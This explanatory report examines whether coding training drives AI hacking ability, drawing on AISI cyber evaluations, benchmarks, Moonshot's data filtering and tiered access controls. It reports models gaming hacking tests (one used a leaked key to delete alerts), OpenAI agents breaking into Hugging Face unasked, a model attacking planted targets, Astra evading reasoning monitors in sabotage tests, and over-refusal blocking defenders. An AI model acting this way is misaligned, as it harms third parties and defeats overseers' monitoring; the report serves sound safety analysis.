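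As with coding tests, a model can pass a hacking test without doing what the designers intended. In ExploitGym, a larger benchmark of 898 flaws, Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw in only 157 cases. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, a model set off alarms, found a key that the designers had left in a log by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Such cheating can inflate a model's score and still show skill, because real attackers also take shortcuts.

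Developers can also train a model on any task that a program can grade. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning on real vulnerabilities. The agent gets a program and a description of a known bug, and has to construct an input that triggers it. Large programs can crash in dozens of ways, so the grader checks that the type and location of the crash match those recorded for the bug. A language model did not work as a grader because it gave different verdicts on the same answer. One public collection supplies tens of thousands of confirmed bugs, far more examples than any other kind of security task offers. A developer that already trains on software repairs could therefore add attack tasks without building much more.

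### What the AI Security Institute found

AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is a suite of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of them.

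OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's expert-level scores as 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 for Mythos Preview, 52.4 for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 for Claude Opus 4.7. The order of the top two means little, because the two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than the 2.8 points between it and GPT-5.5.

The second kind of test is the cyber range. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

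| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No full run; 16 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 full runs; 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 full runs | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 full runs | 3 of 10 full runs |

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office computers of "Cooling Tower", so that failure is not evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version had the same name, which shows how much a model's abilities can change without a new release.

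#### The trend

AISI tracks progress over several years by measuring the length of task a model can handle. It timed human experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. If the length doubled every 4.7 months, it would take almost two years to go from 16 minutes to eight hours. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5, and on every attempt it solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours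 or more.

Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a length. The cap makes the models look weaker than they are. These tests therefore show the direction of the trend clearly, but not how fast the best models are now improving.

#### Networks without defenders

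AISI's cyber ranges, like others, have no active defenders. They also lack much of the usual defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. In "The Last Ones", the attacker also starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it is inside, but that it cannot tell from these results whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses.

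In one scenario in OpenAI's own range, setting off too many alarms locks the attacker out for a while. OpenAI's February 2026 model, GPT-5.3-Codex, failed this scenario after OpenAI removed the shortcut through the log. Later models are much stronger, so the failure doesn't show what models can do now. It does provide a little evidence that scores from undefended ranges overstate what a model could do against people looking for it.

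### Mythos and Astra improved at many things together

Anthropic said that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for cyber skills, and that these skills followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further, stating that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. This stronger claim is hard to apply to any coding model, because ordinary software projects contain many security fixes, and training on their history exposes a model to thousands of vulnerabilities and their solutions.

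The scores are consistent with a general improvement. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6. The coding and mathematics figures come from Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview*, and the exploit figures come from Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| USAMO 2026 (competition mathematics) | 42.3% | 97.6% |
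| ExploitGym (working exploits by the intended flaw, out of 898) | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench (flaws exploited as far as running any code, out of 41) | 0 | 21 |

Mathematics scores rose far more than coding scores did, and proving geometry theorems is not practice for hacking. But SWE-bench scores are already near the maximum, so they may understate the improvement in coding. The exploit tests also give credit only when a model completes a long series of steps. On ExploitBench, all the models could trigger the flaws, but they differed greatly in the later steps.

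OpenAI reported the next big jump in August 2026, with significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity in Astra, a model it later rated Critical. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but the benchmark uses publicly known vulnerabilities, so the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra built working exploits much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test. When experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found new flaws in both and built working exploits from them.

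Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's ExploitGym score as 42.4 per cent. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws can give an attacker full control. If OpenAI used the whole set, Astra therefore reached roughly two thirds of the highest possible score.

A new frontier model differs from the last in size, data and training all at once. When its coding and hacking scores rise together, that is a good reason to expect both to rise again in the next model, but we cannot tell from the scores which change was responsible.

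### What coding-focused training did at OpenAI

OpenAI has sometimes made both a general and a coding version of the same model, which allows a better comparison. It described GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding version of GPT-5.2, as having significantly stronger cyber abilities. Two months later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model, contains results for all three models, some from OpenAI's own range and some from Irregular, a security laboratory.

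| Test | GPT-5.2 (general) | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's range: scenarios passed, of the 11 that all three tried | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Irregular: attacks on networks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The coding version of GPT-5.2 was hardly better at hacking than the general one. It passed one more scenario in OpenAI's cyber range, but that scenario had an unintended weakness that OpenAI has since fixed. In Irregular's tests, it scored the same or worse. Irregular did not use the same harness throughout, so the small differences mean nothing, but a drop from 100 to 68 per cent is hard to reconcile with the idea that more training in coding makes a model better at hacking.

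GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the full set of 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. On a test in which models reproduce changes OpenAI's engineers had made to the company's own code, it did about as well as both earlier models. Its attack skill therefore rose while at least one measure of its coding skill stayed about the same. OpenAI says the new model combined the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2, which may explain the difference. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company also said it had trained the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

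OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the High rating as a precaution. The model passed the company's thresholds on three tests, so OpenAI could not rule out High capability, but it had no definitive evidence of it. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found the model strong on short, well-defined problems and weak at long plans and adapting to changes. The model solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Epoch AI reported that by June, Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7 per cent of its runs on them.

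### Where coding skill did not carry over

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most direct finding against coding skill transferring to hacking. They tested two sizes of SWE-agent-LM, an open-weight model trained to repair software, and general Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes on 323 capture-the-flag tasks. They then trained all the models on 9,464 simulated examples of people solving such tasks. The scores are averages over three sets of tasks.

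| Model | Before security training | After |
|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| Trained on software repair, 7 billion | 0% | 16.7% |
| General, 32 billion | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| Trained on software repair, 32 billion | 12.7% | 26.3% |

Before security training, the models trained on software repair did much worse, and Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skills do not transfer to security. The right-hand column suggests a weaker conclusion, because the repair models almost caught up after a short course of security examples. They had probably kept most of the ability they needed. The smaller one had scored zero because it could no longer follow basic instructions outside the kind of work it had practised. SWE-agent-LM was also built from a coding version of Qwen2.5 that the paper's main results do not include, so part of the difference could come from that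 earlier stage of training.

The finding probably still holds for small models that learn a narrow job by imitation, like those tested, but it is a poor guide to frontier models. Before security training, the best repair model solved 5 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, one of the three sets used. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the top score on Cybench rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025. Irregular attributes a similar rise on its own private tasks to better reasoning, better training data and better tools around the model.

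Newer experiments on transfer also give mixed results. *unix-ctf* (2026) trained a model by trial and reward on Unix tasks, then gave it capture-the-flag problems. The model went from solving 1 of 15 forensics problems to 6, and from 4 of 27 reverse-engineering problems to 7, but did not improve at general skills or at exploiting compiled programs. The same training did not raise the total number of problems solved by a version that had first imitated worked examples. The training tended to help with problems that resembled multi-stage programming, but the models failed some simple puzzles they had solved before.

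Training in security can also improve coding more generally. In *SecureVibe* (2026), training a model to write secure code also raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary test of software repair. But *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) warns that training on one coding task may not help with others, and that researchers often test a model only on the kind of task they trained it for. If practice at one kind of coding doesn't reliably help with another, we should not assume that it helps with hacking.

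#### General models that miss most flaws

Frontier models are still weak at some security work. In *TOSSS* (2026), models had to pick the secure version of a piece of code. They scored about 0.75 on average, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Models built for coding did not always do well, although Codestral, a small coding model from Mistral, scored 0.68 on C and C++ code while Mistral's larger general model scored 0.48. Within a family, newer and larger models tended to do better.

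*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker performance. Six frontier models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, searched for 118 known flaws in five web applications built for the study, without seeing the source code. They found only 4 to 8 per cent of the flaws, or 10 to 19 per cent with extra security tools. When asked to judge whether pieces of source code were vulnerable, the models wrongly flagged 15 to 46 per cent of the harmless ones.

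Dahiya and colleagues build specialised security models and conclude that the world needs such models, so their choice of tests deserves some suspicion. Their results also suggest that the general models had much of the skill but lacked a method for using it. When the researchers put models, including Claude and Gemini, into a workflow that set out the steps a professional tester follows, detection rose above 50 per cent for each type of flaw. GPT-5.4 also refused to help in two or three runs out of five, which lowers its score without showing a lack of ability.

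OpenAI got a very different result on CVE-Bench, which also tests models on web applications without source code. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90 per cent of the time. But a model passes an application in CVE-Bench if it achieves any one of eight kinds of damage, whereas Dahiya and colleagues measured the share of all the flaws that a model found. The same model can therefore look ready for attack, which takes only one flaw, but not for defence, which requires finding them all.

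### Do the scores rise together?

Nobody seems to have published a careful study of how closely coding and cyber scores correlate across many models. The nearest thing is a comparison of trends. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and it estimates from METR's data that the length of software tasks they could complete was doubling every 4.2 months over about the same period. The match is fairly impressive because AISI and METR used different tasks and slightly different models.

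A correlation between models' coding and hacking scores is still weak evidence that one skill produces the other. Newer models tend to be larger and better trained, so they score higher on almost everything. Similarly, schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older.

A study could allow for this with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once we remove the part that a third explains. If r is an ordinary correlation, the formula for coding and cyber scores, allowing for general ability, is

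The partial correlation between coding and cyber scores, controlling for general scores, is (r of coding and cyber − r of coding and general × r of cyber and general) / √[(1 − r² of coding and general) × (1 − r² of cyber and general)].

If coding and cyber scores had a correlation of 0.85, and each had a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, the partial correlation controlling for general ability would be (0.85 − 0.81)/0.19, or about 0.21. Most of the strong apparent link would come from general ability. The real numbers might be quite different, and they would be difficult to find because developers publish so few comparable results. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gave scores for only two coding benchmarks.

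### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

One explanation is that training on code directly improves hacking skill. This is plausible because coding and hacking share skills, and the gains in *unix-ctf* on problems that resemble programming support it. The two versions of GPT-5.2 are evidence against it, and so is *Cyber-Zero*, though it is weaker evidence than Zhuo and colleagues believe.

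Another explanation is that larger and better-trained models are better at everything, including hacking. Mythos Preview's large improvement in mathematics fits this well. So do the results for general models in *Cyber-Zero*, where the versions of Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters solved 13, 20 and 22 per cent of the tasks, respectively, before any security training.

The last is that developers also train models on security tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* describes such training, and OpenAI has acknowledged training GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities. This clearly works, because the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 22 to 33 per cent after Zhuo and colleagues trained it briefly. But if Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is accurate, a model can become extremely good at exploits without such training.

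General ability probably explains most of the big jumps in hacking skill, with security training adding to them. The case that coding practice alone makes a model good at hacking is the weakest of the three. This distinction may not reduce the risk much in practice, because developers now build general ability largely through coding tasks, which are plentiful and easy to mark. A company that wanted a very persistent model with excellent reasoning but no skill at hacking would have to train it some other way.

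An experiment could distinguish between the explanations. A developer would make several copies of one partly trained model, give each the same amount of further training on a different subject, and then test them all on attack tasks that none had seen. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Further training | If coding causes the skill | If general ability causes it | If security training causes it |
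|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | Little gain | Large gain | Little gain |
| Coding, without security examples | Large gain | Large gain | Little gain |
| Security tasks | Some gain | Some gain | Large gain |

Gains in hacking skill would probably come from a mixture of causes, and the experiment could measure how much each contributes. In a hypothetical result, the original model solves 20 per cent of the attack tasks, the copy trained on mathematics 30 per cent, the one trained on coding 34 per cent and the one trained on security 50 per cent. Coding practice would then have added 14 points, of which 10 would have come from any demanding practice and 4 from coding itself. Security training would have added 30 points, 16 more than coding practice.

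*Cyber-Zero* shows that a model can fail a test because the format is unfamiliar, so every copy should get a little practice with the format first. The tasks would have to be new, for the same reason that OpenAI distrusted Astra's perfect score. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a security repair and remove those repairs from the coding examples. The developer should repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, since small models may not behave like large ones.

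Only a few companies could afford this at the frontier. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has tried part of it in reverse by removing attack material from a model's training. Developers probably already train models on different mixtures of data to see which improve their coding agents, and running an attack test on each model would add little cost.

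## Whether the hacking skill can be removed or restricted

A developer that wants to sell a coding agent without helping attackers can try to keep hacking skill out of the model, or leave the skill in and control who can use it. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has tried to keep some of it out. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly control access.

### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in early November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the older Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the later training that turns a general model into a useful agent. This included reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields.

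*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as its post-training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot tested two versions of the model on recently published vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program with its protections switched on, and had to make the program run the agent's own code. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 per cent. K3 had scored 33 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1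 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The filtering therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points that Kimi would otherwise have gained since K3, or about a sixth. Allowing three attempts per task may hide some of the loss, since a weaker model can fail at first and still succeed on a later attempt. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the scores would correspond to success rates per attempt of about 54 per cent without filtering, 43 per cent with it and 12 per cent for K3. On that measure, the filtering removed a little over a quarter of the gain. This is only a rough correction, because real tasks differ in difficulty.

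K3 came out about 14 weeks before K3.1 Pro. At the average pace of progress over those weeks, a sixth of the gain would take a little over two weeks, and a quarter would take about three and a half.

So much skill probably remained for two reasons. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, and K3 had presumably seen plenty of security material before then. The rest of the post-training also made the model better at long, difficult tasks of every kind, which fits the view that general ability explains most of the big jumps in hacking skill. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems generous, because reinforcement learning on security tasks gives a model practice at some of the same work.

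Kimi's coding scores still went up. On Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent, compared with about 56 per cent for K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives coding agents realistic jobs in a terminal, Moonshot reports 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4 per cent and above GPT-6 Astra's 58.2 per cent. But K3.1 Pro had much more training than K3, so its coding would probably have improved even if the filtering did some harm. To measure any harm to coding, Moonshot would have to compare the filtered and unfiltered versions on ordinary coding, as it did on hacking.

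Moonshot's principle is that an open-weight model should not extend the frontier of cyber ability, and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It does not argue that 81 per cent is safe in itself. Moonshot also wants such abilities to spread gradually and to reach defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes the argument seriously but points out that outsiders cannot check a comparison made on Moonshot's internal benchmark. The principle also gives less protection as closed models improve, because the level an open-weight model may reach rises with them.

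### Filtering and unlearning

Filtering usually starts with a program that scores each document or exercise by how closely it resembles attack material. The developer then discards everything that scores above a chosen cut-off. A strict cut-off also removes material that teaches useful programming, but loosening it leaves in material that teaches attacks. The two kinds of material are hard to separate in software because a model can learn both skills from the record of a security fix.

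Unlearning is meant for a model that has already been through training. The developer collects some examples for the model to forget and others for it to keep, then adjusts the parameters to make the model worse at the first set while protecting its performance on the second. In a simple version, the training program tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

error on the examples to keep − λ × error on the examples to forget

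The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight training gives to forgetting. At zero, training does nothing to make the model forget. If λ is very large, the model forgets thoroughly but may no longer write decent code. Even a good test result can mislead, because unlearning may suppress a skill without destroying it, and a little further training may then bring it back.

Both methods work better on facts than on skills. A developer can remove the published details of a particular exploit and lose little else. But explaining why a program crashes takes the same reasoning whether the goal is to fix the bug or exploit it. A developer who trained a model to forget examples of that reasoning would also have to train it to keep very similar ones.

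Removing security material can also make a model less useful to defenders. A coding agent that has seen few vulnerabilities will probably miss more of them in its own code. It might also be worse at programming in general, since *SecureVibe* found that security training improved ordinary software repairs.

Comparisons like Moonshot's are rare, and Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, to publish the same figures. OpenAI also changed the mix of Astra's early training data, but describes this as part of an effort to make the model better behaved. Astra still became the company's first Critical model.

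### Leaving the skill in and restricting its use

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can therefore sell the coding skill to everyone without training a weaker model, and it can tighten or loosen access later. But every copy of the model has the full attack skill, so anyone who stole the parameters would get it too.

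OpenAI protects Astra with several layers of safeguards. The innermost is the model's own refusals. Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of harmful requests and rewarding answers that decline to help. In OpenAI's tests, which try to get disallowed cyber help out of a model, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the requests itself, and a determined attacker will try more than once.

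Another safeguard is classifiers, separate programs that estimate whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. For Astra, OpenAI improved the safeguards' ability to take earlier conversations into account, because a request can look harmless without that context. OpenAI also looks for misuse that has already happened and acts against those responsible.

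Identity checks let OpenAI give different users different levels of access. Individuals can verify their identity online, and businesses can request access for a whole team, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The company later required individual members to use a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that members who had not set one up by September 1, 2026 would return to ordinary access. Passkeys make vetted accounts, which are valuable to attackers, harder to steal.

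OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) opened the programme in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) gave the principle behind it, that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". By August the company had expanded Daybreak, its security project, with tiers called Blue and Red, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes. With the ordinary settings included, there are roughly four levels of access:

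| Level | Who gets it | What the model helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged account | Users OpenAI considers a higher risk | Coding, with refusals covering a wider range of security questions |
| Ordinary access | Anyone | Coding and less risky security work |
| Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | Finding and repairing vulnerabilities |
| Daybreak Red | A limited number of vetted customers | Attacking systems with permission, to test them |

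When OpenAI released Astra, it limited use of the model for advanced security work to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue. Fried (2026), *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, distinguishes this broad release from access to the model's full power. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for security work, which went first to some Daybreak Red customers. Johnson (2026), *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, reports OpenAI's claim that the new model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Vetted users may therefore get a stronger model as well as fewer refusals.

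Governments sometimes decide who may use a model. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had taken its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The government then let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

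### Why a good filter mostly stops innocent people

Any filter makes mistakes, and when attacks are rare, most of the requests it stops will be legitimate. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95 per cent of malicious requests but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. These are illustrative numbers, not OpenAI's. A million requests would then divide like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
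|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged requests (0.94 per cent) are malicious, even though the filter classifies 99 per cent of all requests correctly, because legitimate requests vastly outnumber malicious ones. For half the flagged requests to be malicious, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 legitimate requests.

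The mistakes will also fall mostly on defenders, since their work looks most like an attack. Suppose 20,000 of the legitimate requests come from people doing security work, and the filter wrongly flags 40 per cent of those but only 0.2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 8,000 security requests and 1,960 others. Because that is still only about 1 per cent of all legitimate requests, a developer looking at the average would not see how often the filter stops defenders.

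This is a good argument for tiers. In a group of accounts where 1 request in 100 is malicious, 49 per cent of the requests the same filter flagged would be malicious, so strict treatment would make more sense. Among properly vetted defenders, malicious requests should be even rarer than 1 in 10,000, so the filter would do almost nothing except interrupt the defenders' work. The developer can reasonably relax it for this group if the vetting works, but an attacker who got a vetted account would then face a weaker filter.

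False alarms also add up over a coding agent's long jobs. If a monitor checks each of an agent's 300 steps and has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping any one of them, it will interrupt about 26 per cent of legitimate jobs. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, long-running agents and tasks that seem unrelated to security. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a business connects its own software directly to the model, the task stops.

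### What defenders complain about

Complaints about refusals began well before Astra. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that some of OpenAI's security partners had found earlier GPT models refusing questions that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI responded with a more permissive model for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. These accounts fit GPT-5.4's frequent refusals in the tests by Dahiya and colleagues.

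Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), an article on a French technology site, describes security researchers leaving restricted American models for unrestricted open ones, some of them Chinese, which they can run on their own machines. The American developers lose customers and the chance to monitor the work. A rule meant to reduce misuse can therefore move both legitimate and illegitimate users to models whose use no one monitors.

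Even vetted researchers can lose their access. In August 2026, as OpenAI was tightening its controls, researchers reported that their access under the Trusted Access programme had been revoked. The source is SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a news summary, so it is weak evidence of how many people were affected or why. The passkey rule does not seem to be the reason, since its deadline was September 1. A small security firm may care less about the reason than about the risk of losing an essential tool in the middle of a job.

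OpenAI says the friction is temporary. It expected Astra's safeguards to get in the way more than it ultimately intends, and says it will keep adjusting them and expand access through Daybreak. In August it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the longer term, it wants very few users to need the Trusted Access programme. That would require classifiers far better at telling defenders from attackers, because loosening the filter for everyone would let more attackers through.

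There is also a dispute over the data vetted users give up in return for access. In late October OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had set their accounts not to share it. Some worried that their work would help train models that compete with their own businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The distinction between training and preventing abuse is reasonable, but OpenAI has an obvious conflict of interest because it watches how defenders work and also sells security tools.

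Matin had said in April that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. A vetting programme probably can't avoid this entirely, because a large bank can get through the process more easily than the unpaid maintainer of a library the bank depends on.

### When no attacker is involved

Identity checks don't stop an agent that attacks someone without being asked to. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no malicious customer to refuse. OpenAI therefore treats unauthorised actions by the model as a separate danger from misuse.

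OpenAI has since built a test based on that incident. It took the hardest tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark and placed tempting targets in the surrounding system to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get past an automatic reviewer that had turned down one of its actions. These results are encouraging, but a company naturally gets better at preventing an incident it knows about. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, so that it would stick to the systems a customer had told it to test.

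As a second layer, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and stops anything that looks unauthorised. But OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to hide, and OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

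If filtering training data worked better, it would have an advantage over restricting use. A model that cannot build an exploit is less dangerous whoever is using it, and also when nobody has asked it to attack anything. Restrictions on use leave the skill in place, so they have to catch every serious misuse.

### Models that anyone can download

Restrictions work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account bans. The downloaded model may still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse that training easily.

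Moonshot's choice to filter the training data makes sense because users cannot re-enable a skill the model never learned. But brief security training may restore much of that skill, as it did in *Cyber-Zero*. Filtering therefore makes an open-weight model harder to misuse, but does not rule out misuse.

How long open-weight models take to match a restricted one therefore matters. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The table also includes AISI's December result for Kimi K3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2 is from Z.ai and V4-Pro is from DeepSeek, both Chinese companies.

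| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Three new cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

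The July estimate for narrow tasks rests on 70 exercises, only eight of them at expert level. AISI considers the longer lag on cyber ranges weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

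It was unclear in July whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Kimi K3 well below the most recent frontier models. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *On Kimi K3*, a post on the blog thezvi, estimated that the model was at least four months, and probably six, behind the closed frontier in general ability.

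K3.1 Pro closed much of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach this level on AISI's ranges. One of the three ranges, "Doing Life", simulates a small company that follows basic security advice, with real-time antivirus software on every machine and cryptographically signed network traffic. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Ten runs are too few to show which model is better. Neither model finished the hardest range.

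AISI had switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 for the comparison, while K3.1 Pro ran as released and refused nothing. A successful run cost about $42 (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). In June, the US government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. By November, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these ranges, even after Moonshot's filtering.

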